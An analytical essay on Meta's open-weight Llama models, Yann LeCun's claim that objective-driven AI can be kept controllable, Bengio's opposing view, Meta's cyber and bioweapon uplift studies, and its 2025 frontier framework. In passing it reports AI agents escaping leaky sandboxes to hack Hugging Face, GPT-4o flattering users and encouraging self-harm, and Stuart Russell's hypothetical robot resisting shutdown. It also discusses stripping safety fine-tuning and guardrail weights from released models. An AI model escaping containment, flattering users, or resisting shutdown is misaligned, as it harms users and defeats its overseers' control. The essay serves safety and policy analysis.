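# Meta's open-weight AI models, the partial retreat of 2025, and the claim that advanced AI can be controlled

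## LeCun's claim that advanced AI will be controllable

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is run by its co-founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Since 2023 it has published large AI models, including the Llama series, for anyone to download. For most of that time its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, argued in public that people can build advanced AI so that it stays under their control. In 2025 and 2026 Meta began keeping some of its models private. Whether this means Meta has given up on LeCun's claim depends on what he claimed and whether the claim was ever a reason for giving models away.

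LeCun is one of the founders of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for that work. He was chief AI scientist and vice president at Meta (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*), where he founded the Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR). He left in 2025 to start a company, AMI Labs. According to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he is the only one of the three prizewinners who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI.

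### What open weights let a stranger do

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to users. Producing the weights takes an expensive training run, but copying them takes only a download. In a closed release, the developer keeps the file on its own servers and sends users only the model's answers, while in an open-weight release it publishes the file. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes open-weight from "open source", which in the strict sense also covers the training data and code needed to rebuild the model from scratch. Many models that developers advertise as open source are only open-weight.

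Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own hardware without being monitored, share copies, and retrain it. Fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a small set of new examples, changes the model's behaviour at a tiny fraction of the original cost. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews how this affects the usual safeguards. Users can simply choose not to run the external filters that block harmful requests. Refusals trained into the model last longer, but enough fine-tuning removes them too, and people have already done this to thousands of text models now in circulation. According to the paper, tamper-resistant training can at most make removing them onerous. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable. Several teams have reduced a model's knowledge of biological weapons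 risks this way, though another team found one version of the method ineffective on an OpenAI model. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often failed to detect it.

The safeguards on closed models can also be defeated. Users "jailbreak" the models by finding prompts that get past their refusals, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which researchers have used to undo safeguards. But the developer of a closed model can still respond when a problem is found. Casper and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI. After an update in April 2025, outside testers found that its GPT-4o model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. When Casper and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded over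 three million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have taken down its own copy and published a warning, but every other copy would have kept working.

The same properties account for the benefits. Independent researchers can examine the internals of an open model, as they did with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and no single company decides who may use it. But a developer who publishes weights decides on access once, for all future users, including people who will have better tools for altering the model than anyone has at release.

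### A machine that plans against a cost

LeCun's claim about control concerns a kind of system that differs a good deal from the models Meta was releasing. He described it at length in June 2022 in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper with no experiments. He claims almost none of its ideas as new, but proposes a way to fit them together. The design has six modules, according to Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. The world model and the cost module matter most for safety.

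A world model is a learned predictor. It takes the present state of the world and an action that the system might take, and returns the state that would follow:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

Here s(t) is the system's summary of the situation at time t, a(t) is the action, and f is what the system has learned. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a senior Google executive, LeCun reduces this to "state, action, next state". The summary deliberately omits most of the detail. Nobody can predict every pixel of a video, but a system that has learned which features matter may still predict that a cup pushed off a table will fall.

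With such a predictor, the system can plan by searching. It estimates the current state, proposes a sequence of actions, and runs the world model forward step by step to see where the sequence leads. The cost module scores each predicted state, with higher numbers for worse states, and adds up the scores. The system then adjusts the sequence to lower the total until it stops finding improvements. It carries out only the first action or two before observing the world again and replanning. Control engineers have used this method for decades and call it model-predictive control. LeCun's addition is that the machine learns the world model, and part of the cost module, from experience.

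In a lecture at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, divided the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the system is from its goal, and guardrail objectives, which he describes as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". Writing G for the guardrail cost of a state and λ for the weight it carries, the system picks the actions a(0), …, a(T−1) that minimise

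task cost + λ × [G(s(1)) + G(s(2)) + … + G(s(T))]

The guardrail term covers every state along the way, so a plan that ends well but passes through something forbidden still pays for it.

Suppose a warehouse cart has to take a box to a loading bay. The task cost is the number of seconds the delivery takes, or 40 if the cart never sets off. The guardrail cost is 1 for every second the world model predicts the cart will be within a metre of a person, and its weight λ is 50. A worker is kneeling in the aisle on the most direct route, and the cart would spend two seconds within a metre of him if it went that way.

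| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost × 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct aisle | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Detour by the back wall | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Stay put | 40 | 0 | 40 |

If the cart minimizes only the task cost, it takes the direct aisle. With the guardrail, it takes the detour, without needing to be trained on kneeling workers. This approach is attractive because the engineer writes down what must not happen, and the search finds a way to avoid it in situations she never thought of.

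The example also shows where the design can fail. The cart takes the detour only if 10 + 2λ is greater than 16, which requires a weight λ above 3. At a weight of 1, it drives past the worker despite the guardrail. An uncertain prediction can also cause failure. If the world model puts a 5% chance on the worker still being in the aisle, and the system plans for the average case, the direct route has a cost of 10 + 5 = 15, which is lower than the detour's 16. A system that plans for the worst case would still take the detour, and LeCun allows for either method. The problems he lists as unsolved include planning with an inaccurate world model and learning the cost terms. The second may be harder. Distance from a person is easy to compute, but it is much less clear what function of a machine's learned internal state would have a high value when the machine is deceiving someone.

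Two features of the 2022 design weaken the guarantee further. LeCun insists that the built-in part of the cost must be closed to learning and to outside modification, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Yet a separate module, the configurator, sets the weights on those built-in terms so that the system can concentrate on different things at different times, which means that a fixed term can still be given less weight. Because planning is slow, the system can also train a fast reflex to imitate its planned actions, then act on the reflex without consulting the world model or the cost. The guardrail shapes the reflex only during training, so nothing checks the reflex in situations that training did not cover. LeCun could presumably repair both problems, for example by fixing the guardrail weights and checking reflexes before they run, but the design in the paper is not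 quite "safe by construction".

### Four claims that travel together

LeCun is usually associated with a general optimism about AI. That optimism consists of at least four separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

LeCun's controllability thesis is that people can build such systems so that humans keep setting their goals and limits. In his Harvard slides he writes that "Objective-Driven AI systems will be made subservient to humans." In the conversation with Manyika he compares future AI to a staff of research assistants cleverer than their professor, and says "we will still be their boss". The claim is conditional, and nobody has yet built such a system at anything like human level. The mathematics of planning supports the claim if the system has a good world model and the right guardrails. With both, the planner in the cart example will give the right answer every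 time. The dispute is over whether anyone can supply them for a machine that acts in the whole world.

He also expects AI to become safe as aviation did, through gradual engineering. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a talk in which he made the comparison with aeroplanes. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI development with proper safety standards is "safer than building a jet", in a translation from the Korean of 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He thinks progress comes gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman machine will appear overnight. In his Harvard slides, the method for solving the alignment problem is "trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems". A sandbox is a sealed-off computer environment that prevents a program from doing harm outside it.

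In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs built on its language models that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, the main repository for open models. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. The agents were doing as instructed, he said, and "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the cause, but the incident is still awkward for him, because his method of trial and error depends on safe sandboxes, and one of the best-funded laboratories in the world had built a leaky one. Aviation did learn from its crashes, as an engineer would point out, but partly because authorities could ground every aircraft of a faulty type. No one can withdraw a model that way once its weights are on a hundred thousand hard drives.

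LeCun also argues that today's systems are too weak to be dangerous. "Current AI is not smart enough to control humanity," 박 reports him saying in Seoul (again in translation). Alcolea (2026), in *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*, sums up his view as being that current models are a predictive keyboard on vitamins. But a model far too weak to control humanity can still help someone rob a bank. Unlike the claim about future systems, this one can only hold for a time, since LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain. It has also aged the worst. In 2024 his slides listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools among the things that language models are not good for. In Seoul he granted that AI can prove theorems, and he made an exception for mathematics and software when he described current AI as replaying what humanity already knows. Software is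 the field in which the agents broke into Hugging Face.

LeCun's remaining claim is about people misusing AI more than about the AI itself. His answer at Harvard to the question of what happens if bad people get hold of powerful AI was "Their Evil AI will be taken down by the Good Guys' AI police." By October 2026 he was giving reasons for a similar view. According to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), a report on his Seoul remarks by the Chinese financial site 金融界, he argued that AI may in the long run favour those who defend computer networks, because defenders usually have more resources and can share what they learn more openly than attackers can.

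One can accept some of these four claims and reject others. A regulator who takes the aviation comparison seriously might oppose open release because openly released models can't be recalled. Someone who thinks guardrail objectives are hopeless might still support open models because they consider current ones weak. LeCun tends to make all four claims together when journalists ask him about doom, which makes them sound like one argument.

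### Llama is the wrong kind of system

The claim about objective-driven systems offers no comfort about language models, and LeCun has been blunt about this. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and each choice depends on the text so far. In its pure form no part of it predicts the consequences of an answer and scores them before the answer goes out. "They are not controllable," LeCun told the Harvard audience. He backed this with a small calculation. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

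P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is right about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 tries. LeCun concluded that no one could fix this without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Systems built on language models now write out long chains of reasoning, notice mistakes and go back, and some of them produce long proofs that a computer then checks. This would be nearly impossible if the formula described them. LeCun answers that such systems are no longer pure language models. He told Manyika that models which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are doing a primitive form of the search he has in mind. His answer has some merit, but it means that the formula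 can no longer be used to argue against the systems people use.

LeCun's other argument has held up better. In a public reply to Bengio in February 2026, which the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that language models are "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and only emulate the people who wrote their training text. Developers try to compensate with fine-tuning, which makes bad answers rarer but doesn't rule them out. LeCun drew the same contrast in a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he said he wants systems that are controllable and safe "by design" rather than through fine-tuning, as language models are now. In Seoul he seems to have both defended fine-tuning and admitted its limits on the same day. According to 박, he said that developers can fine-tune language models not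 to give dangerous answers. According to 金融界, he conceded that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain them fully and that jailbreaks get through. These statements are compatible if the aim is only to make dangerous answers rarer, but that falls short of control in the sense of the 2022 paper.

LeCun's Harvard slides call language models uncontrollable, and they also promote Llama 2, itself a language model, as free, open and available for commercial use. These positions are consistent, but his claim that advanced AI will be controllable therefore could not justify releasing Llama. The justification had to come from the weakness of current models or from the good that many people would do with them.

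### From control to release

Suppose someone builds the system LeCun hopes for, an objective-driven one with an excellent world model and well-chosen guardrails, and it obeys. Should its developer publish the weights?

In the cart example, the guardrail is a term in a sum, and anyone who holds the software can set its weight, λ, to zero. The total for the direct aisle then falls from 110 to 10, and the cart drives at the worker. The cart is still fully under control, but the person controlling it does not mind hitting him. LeCun requires that the built-in cost be closed to external modification, which a developer can enforce on its own servers but not on a stranger's computer. A guardrail in its own module, with its own weight, is presumably also easier to find and remove than a language model's refusals, which take some data and effort to fine-tune away.

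In his reply to Bengio, LeCun promises that "the system *must* fulfill the goal we give it", where "we" means whoever is running the system. Better control lowers the risk that people will be unable to direct the system or shut it down. It does not by itself reduce the risk of misuse, in which someone uses the system to do harm, and it could make misuse worse, since an obedient tool is more useful to a criminal than an erratic one.

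Something else has to carry LeCun from controllability to openness, and he does supply it. At Harvard he argued that AI assistants will come to mediate everything people do online and hold the whole of human knowledge. These platforms must therefore be open source, because otherwise "our culture will be controlled by a few companies" on the American West Coast or in China. Put this together with the AI police and the missing premise reads roughly as follows: when powerful AI is in everyone's hands, the people who use it well will contain those who strip out the guardrails, and whatever harm gets through will be smaller than the harm of leaving it to a few firms. (Zuckerberg has his own version, about a balance of power.)

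This is a claim about politics and about the odds between attack and defence, and its truth doesn't depend on whether objective-driven AI works. It is more plausible in some fields than in others. Defenders of computer networks can use a model to find a hole and then patch it, as LeCun argued in Seoul. Özcan and colleagues mention the creation of new pathogens alongside automated cyberattacks, and there the defender is much worse off, because nobody can immunise a population overnight and the attacker may need to succeed only once. Even for networks, the good guys' need for powerful AI doesn't by itself justify open weights, because a developer could give the AI to them first and to everyone else later. Staged release of this kind is one of the options that Casper and colleagues want researchers to develop. LeCun's worry about concentrated power rules it out, since a company would decide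 who the good guys are. His case for open weights therefore rests mainly on that worry, with the argument about AI police in support.

It is not entirely clear how far LeCun would push this. In the conversation with Manyika, he accepted that one could set a higher bar for publishing research close to products, for safety or geopolitical reasons, but warned that secrecy slows down whoever practises it. By June 2026 he no longer worked for Meta. That month, according to Alcolea, he said that blocking an AI because one thinks it dangerous is medieval obscurantism.

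### Bengio's opposite premise

Bengio agrees with LeCun that present systems are unsafe, but concludes that AI should be built without goals. His side argues that a capable machine pursuing a goal has reason to pursue other things along the way, such as staying switched on, and that its designers may not notice until it is too capable to correct. In June 2025 he launched a research organisation, LawZero, in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic backers according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares its project, a "Scientist AI", to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. It would have no goals and no memory from one question to the next, and would only estimate how probable a statement is, given other statements. It could then monitor less trustworthy agents by estimating, before each action, how likely that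 action is to cause harm. LeCun replied in February 2026 that he disagreed with the whole premise, because no system can do anything useful without an objective. He said AI should have goals and be unable to do anything except fulfil them within its guardrails. He had addressed the worry about self-preservation years earlier, in a Facebook debate that Parlons Futur has reposted. The standard example, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is a robot that resists being switched off because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. LeCun answered that the robot has no more reason to preserve itself once the coffee has arrived, and that only a fool would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms.

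That answer works for coffee, but less well for jobs that never finish, such as running a power grid or keeping a company profitable, and people will want capable machines most for those jobs. In such jobs, safety depends entirely on the safeguard terms, which brings back the question of whether anyone can write them. Bengio and LeCun are closer on mechanism than their tone suggests, since both want something to examine an action before the machine takes it. But Bengio does not trust an examiner that is part of a machine with goals, while LeCun thinks a machine without goals is useless. Neither has yet built his system at a large enough scale to show who is right.

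Bengio's premise, if correct, would be a reason not to build LeCun's machines at all, whether open or closed. It is relevant to Meta's conduct only if Meta ever withheld a model because it feared losing control of it. Withholding a model for fear that others would misuse it would instead weigh against LeCun's premise about many hands. Withholding one to protect revenue would be evidence about Meta's market, not about whether AI is controllable. So for each release decision, we need to establish what Meta withheld, what reason it gave, and whether that reason concerned control, misuse or business.

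## The Llama releases of 2023 and 2024

Meta published its AI research long before it had a language model that outsiders wanted. Goldman (2024) reports in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that when Zuckerberg recruited LeCun in 2013 to run the lab that became FAIR, LeCun first asked whether Facebook would open-source its work, and the answer pleased him. Between February 2023 and July 2024, the company extended this practice to language models with four releases, the last of which came close to the best closed models of the day.

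| Model | Release | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7, 13, 33, 65 | Researchers only, on application; no commercial use |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | Free commercial use, except for companies with over 700 million monthly users; no using it to improve other language models |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 8, 70 | Much the same as Llama 2 |
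| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 8, 70, 405 | Same limit on large companies; developers may use it to improve other models |

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. The license terms changed most between the first Llama model and the second, after the first had leaked.

### How Llama 2 came to be open

By LeCun's account, Meta restricted access to the first LLaMA to avoid another scandal. In November 2022, FAIR had released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, which produced citations to papers that did not exist and text explaining the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta's researchers shut it down after three days of criticism. When LLaMA was ready a few months later, researchers had to apply for access. Asked why, LeCun answered on X that last time "people threw vitriol at our face".

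The restriction failed within weeks, as the full model spread across the message board 4chan and AI communities. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that posted it. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, told Goldman that the attempt to restrict access "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". In June two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg about the danger of fraud, malware and harassment. But Meta's leaders also learned from the leak how many developers wanted a model they could alter and run themselves. LeCun recalls people telling the company that it could create an entire industry.

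Before the first model came out, Meta's legal and policy teams warned Zuckerberg that the company would take the blame if people with bad intentions used the code, the New York Times (2023) reported. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, told him that open-source AI could attract regulators who were already targeting the company, according to two people familiar with her concerns. GZERO Media describes the same disagreement and credits LeCun with proposing an open release. When Meta debated openness again for Llama 2, other executives, whom Goldman does not name, asked what would happen if someone used the model to go on a hacking spree, and how Meta could charge for something its customers were used to getting free. These objections concern misuse, liability and revenue, and nobody in these accounts objected that Meta might lose control of the model itself.

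LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who headed FAIR, argued for release. As Goldman reports it, they said outside developers would make Llama better, faster and at lower cost, which would help Meta catch up with its rivals. The leaders debated it in weekly calls. LeCun told the story again at the VivaTech conference in Paris, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He said that he and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had argued vehemently for release until Zuckerberg announced, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." The two accounts name different main allies and quote Zuckerberg differently, and LeCun is the source for most of both. In both, he pressed for release and Zuckerberg made the decision. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, also remembers Zuckerberg asking everyone whether they were "for, anti, or in the middle" before he decided.

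LeCun had much less to do with building the models. The first LLaMA came out of FAIR, which he no longer ran. Zuckerberg then assembled a new group from across the company, including some FAIR staff, and put Al-Dahle in charge. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast interview from April 2024, Zuckerberg describes it as a second group, set up alongside FAIR to build leading models and put them into Meta's products. Goldman credits LeCun with advocacy and with FAIR's culture of publishing, but not with any of the engineering. This is largely unsurprising, given his opinion of language models. His reasons for wanting Llama 2 open would have applied to any useful software.

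### A licence that critics would not call open source

Llama 2 was "free for research and commercial use", but Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release to ask for permission, which Meta could refuse. The test applied only at release, so a start-up that passed 700 million users later would keep its rights. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, noted that the threshold seemed to shut out Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat. An analyst told her that Meta wanted the model to be widely used, but not by competitors at Meta's expense. Zuckerberg gave Patel another commercial reason. He wanted cloud companies that would resell the model, such as Microsoft and Amazon, to agree to share the revenue with Meta.

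The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*. Its definition forbids licences to discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. The user limit breaks the first rule, and Meta's acceptable use policy breaks the second by banning a long list of uses, from malware and weapons to critical infrastructure and controlled drugs. The organisation argues that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. Linux reached medical devices and rockets because its licence let people use it for anything.

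Meta also kept its training data private. Clegg responded to such criticism by saying that only a handful of scientific and low-performing models would meet a strict definition. He said the debate reminded him of people who insist that vinyl is the only good way to hear music.

Meta changed its licence terms slightly in July 2024. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) compares the two licences line by line and shows that Meta dropped the ban on using Llama to improve other language models. Anyone who distributed a model made that way had to begin its name with "Llama". The limit on large companies and the use policy stayed. In a later post, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative repeated its verdict and objected that newer licences excluded people in the European Union. That exclusion applies to Meta's multimodal models, which handle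 images as well as text, and does not affect Llama 3.1.

The use policy was the only part of the licence aimed at misuse, and it was one of the two things that open-source advocates most wanted Meta to remove. It is unclear how much protection it gave. The software developer Simon Willison observed that researchers had mostly ignored the ban on improving other models while it was in force. Meta's policy for Llama 2 also forbids military use, yet in November 2024, as Goldman notes, Reuters reported that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama. A licence gives Meta grounds to sue, but it cannot stop anyone from running a copy, and the people Newstead was worried about are the least likely to obey it.

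### The July 2024 essay

Llama 3.1 405B was a much larger step than its version number suggests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, using almost 50 times as much computation as for the largest Llama 2. On MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, it scored 87.3%, against 89.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 89.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both closed models. It trailed Claude by more on a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 51.1% against Claude's 59.4%. At full precision it needed 16 of the best chips then available, spread over two machines, although Meta also released a compressed version that could run on one machine. Companies, universities and well-funded criminal groups could therefore run the model, though hobbyists could not run it at home.

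On the day of the release Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay that remains the fullest statement of why Meta gave its models away. Much of it is openly about Meta's business interests. Apple and Google had for years restricted what Meta's phone apps could do, and he did not want to depend on a rival's AI as well. If Llama became the industry standard, as Linux had, outside developers would improve it and build tools that Meta could use. Meta had already benefited in this way from publishing its data-centre designs. The industry adopted them, production rose and prices fell, which Zuckerberg estimated to Patel had saved the company billions of dollars. He added that if outsiders found a way to run the models 10% more cheaply, this alone would save Meta billions more. He thought rivals would gain little because they already had comparable models. Openly releasing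 Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue", he wrote, because Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not rely on selling access to a model.

*Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (The Star, 2024) reports a less flattering view from doubters, who said Meta had come late and was trying to blow open a field that others led. That view is compatible with the essay's whole business case, which does not depend on whether advanced AI is controllable. Zuckerberg could have made nearly all the same arguments about database software. The same is true of the benefits he promised developers, such as adapting a model to their own needs and keeping their data away from the companies that sell closed models. But the argument about revenue holds only as long as Meta does not sell access to its models.

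The essay distinguishes intentional harm from unintentional harm, which an AI system causes without its operators meaning to. Zuckerberg's examples of unintentional harm range from bad health advice to the more futuristic fear of a system that copies itself or pursues some goal at humanity's expense. He argues that open models should be safer in this respect because many more people can examine them, just as open-source software has tended to be more secure because many people look for its bugs.

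Controllability does matter here, and the comparison with software is weaker than it looks. A programmer who reads open-source code can find the faulty line, and the correction reaches everyone who updates. Nobody can read billions of weights that way. Outside researchers can find faults in an open model, but fixing them takes more training, and the old copies stay in circulation. For bad health advice, slow and patchy correction may be good enough. For a system that pursues a goal against the wishes of the people running it, scrutiny is useful only if they can still correct the system after they notice. Zuckerberg assumed without argument that they could, which is close to LeCun's thesis.

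On misuse, meaning intentional harm, Zuckerberg started from the view that a model should count as dangerous only if it helps people do more harm than they could with information they can quickly find through a search engine. He argued that if everyone has models of about the same generation, governments and big institutions can use their far greater computing power to keep a lone criminal in check, much as Meta's own systems catch people who abuse its social networks. He thought secrecy would not help much against a hostile state such as China, because its spies could steal the weights anyway.

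Patel had pressed Zuckerberg on this in April. Zuckerberg gave the example of computer security, where someone who uses a weaker AI to attack a system protected by a stronger one "will succeed less". Patel asked what would happen if biological weapons were different, and Zuckerberg replied that he was not sure everything was like computer security. He conceded that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if no other AI balanced him. Zuckerberg was more confident in the essay than in the interview, although nothing in the three months between them had settled the point. More computing power helps a defender search for security holes, but pathogens remain a harder case for his argument.

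Zuckerberg's last major argument in the essay is that open source would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). This argument and the one about large actors both assume that whoever runs an AI can direct it. A bank's defensive AI protects the bank only if it does what the bank wants, and a company gains no power from a machine it cannot steer. Both arguments assume less than LeCun's thesis does, because any method of control that works well enough for the defenders would do. If control failed altogether, the balance of power would be the wrong concern, and having many people run copies would probably make matters worse.

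### Did Llama 3 help attackers?

Before the release, Meta tested Zuckerberg's comparison with a search engine in two studies of uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something over what existing resources allow.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the hacking study in the most detail. The participants were 62 Meta employees who volunteered. Half were experts in breaking into computer systems, and the other half had technical jobs but no such expertise. Each had an hour to attack a practice target using the internet but no language model, then another hour to attack a different target of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3 405B. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed, from scouting the network to gaining full privileges, and how long each took.

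With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6% fewer. Individual results varied so widely that neither difference was statistically significant. No novice finished a whole attack. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent.

They also acknowledged that the study could detect only large effects, so it cannot rule out a moderate one, and the novices' result points in the worrying direction. That result is also hard to interpret because everyone worked without the model first, so practice may have improved the second score. But by the second stage some volunteers were late for meetings, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers, which may have lowered that score. If half the volunteers had started with the model, the researchers could have separated its help from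 the effect of practice.

The study of chemical and biological weapons put people with either no formal training or a moderate amount in teams of two. Each team had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, covering how to obtain an agent, produce it, turn it into a weapon and deliver it. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored the plans for accuracy, detail, and likelihood of avoiding detection and of succeeding. Meta's researchers found that access to Llama 3 did not significantly improve the plans, either overall or when they separated the results by model size and type of weapon, and judged the added risk from release to be low.

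This was the better design, since it had a proper control group and gave the model good tools. The Llama team said a statistical check had found the sample large enough, but it published neither the number of participating teams nor their scores, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the study might have missed. The study measured plans on paper and left out laboratory work, where real attempts tend to go wrong and where sustained advice might help most. The team's description also does not make clear whether participants used a version of Llama with its refusals removed. That version is the main concern, because people can undo a model's safety training once its weights are public. Wan and colleagues' main recommendation against misuse was that cloud companies hosting Llama should run Llama Guard 3, a filter that Meta released with it, but this would not prevent misuse by people who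 host their own copies.

Both studies tested people using Llama as a tool, so their results are evidence about misuse. Wan and colleagues also had the models attempt a cyberattack on their own. Over 85 runs, the models found open ports efficiently but failed every time they tried to exploit a weakness. The researchers cautioned that better prompting, fine-tuning or tools might achieve more. Given these results, Meta had reasonable grounds to publish Llama 3 in July 2024. The results are now dated, since the break-in at Hugging Face came two years later.

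### The conditions Zuckerberg had already attached

Some people at Meta spoke as if openness were a principle with no exceptions. Fortune (2024) reported that Manohar Paluri, a vice president, told a conference in December 2024 that it was "ridiculous" to imagine a world that would "enclose AI and have an API for intelligence". An API lets a company sell access to a model without releasing the model itself. Zuckerberg had been more careful. On a podcast in 2023, according to The Decoder, he defended openness partly on the grounds that current systems were still limited, and said that Meta would need to reconsider if AI reached superintelligence.

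He went further with Patel in April 2024, saying, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do." He said Meta would not release a model if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked what kind of change he had in mind, Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract, but said that a model's bad behaviour matters less than whether Meta can mitigate it.

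Patel pointed out that if the mitigation consists of fine-tuning, people who have the weights can remove it. "That's true," Zuckerberg said, and he agreed that some people in bad faith would try. Meta's only defenses against them are to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, which Zuckerberg mentioned as an option, or to count on the model being too weak to matter. His test therefore comes down to a limit on capability, and he did not say where that limit was.

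When Patel asked about a model that lied to its developers during training, Zuckerberg talked about errors that models make by accident, and then about people who spread misinformation on purpose. He did not think a runaway improvement in AI was particularly likely, because limits on energy and chips would slow it. LeCun also expects gradual progress, but Zuckerberg did not use LeCun's other argument, that engineers can build guardrails into the machine.

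Zuckerberg also set a business condition. Patel asked whether he would give away a model that cost $10 billion to develop if it were entirely safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg answered. He said the economics would be "trickier" if the model itself became the product, because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity, but he did not think that had happened yet.

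Meta's policy was therefore always conditional, as the full interview made clear. But the July essay, which far more people read, left out these reservations and invited developers to build on Llama as a lasting standard. The conditions were also so loose that Meta could have withheld almost any future model without breaking its word, by citing either danger or its own interests. Patel said he wished Meta had a written framework, as other laboratories did, specifying which findings would rule out a release. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point on the existential risk side" and said that the company was concentrating on the harms it saw today, such as fraud and violence. Meta did not publish such a framework until February 2025.

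## The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

Meta had already promised governments a framework of the kind Patel had asked for. On 21 May 2024, during an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Meta, had agreed to voluntary commitments. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks were intolerable unless the company reduced them. If the company could not reduce them, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

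This was new for Meta. Around the time of the Seoul summit, a blog post comparing the laboratories' policies, *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, noted that Meta had "nothing like an RSP". RSP stands for responsible scaling policy, Anthropic's name for its rules on when a model needs stronger safeguards.

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, about a week before the Paris summit. The framework kept openness as the default and set out the exceptions. In the accompanying post, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta wrote that "open sourcing AI is not optional" and called it essential to American leadership.

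### From a catastrophe to a rating

Most developers set their thresholds by what a model can do. In the framework, Meta (2025) started from the harm instead, on the grounds that capabilities change quickly and have good uses as well as bad, while the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same. An outcome had to meet four criteria to be included:

- **Plausible:** Meta could trace a causal path to it and simulate at least one scenario along that path.
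- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring it about today with existing tools, at that scale, with those attackers or for that cost.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the effects at once, or could do nothing to repair them.

Six outcomes qualified. Three involved computers: a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company, the automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular software before anyone can patch them, and fraud large enough to cause widespread economic damage. The others were the spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with little or moderate skill, the spread of known high-impact biological weapons to skilled groups, and the development of new biological weapons.

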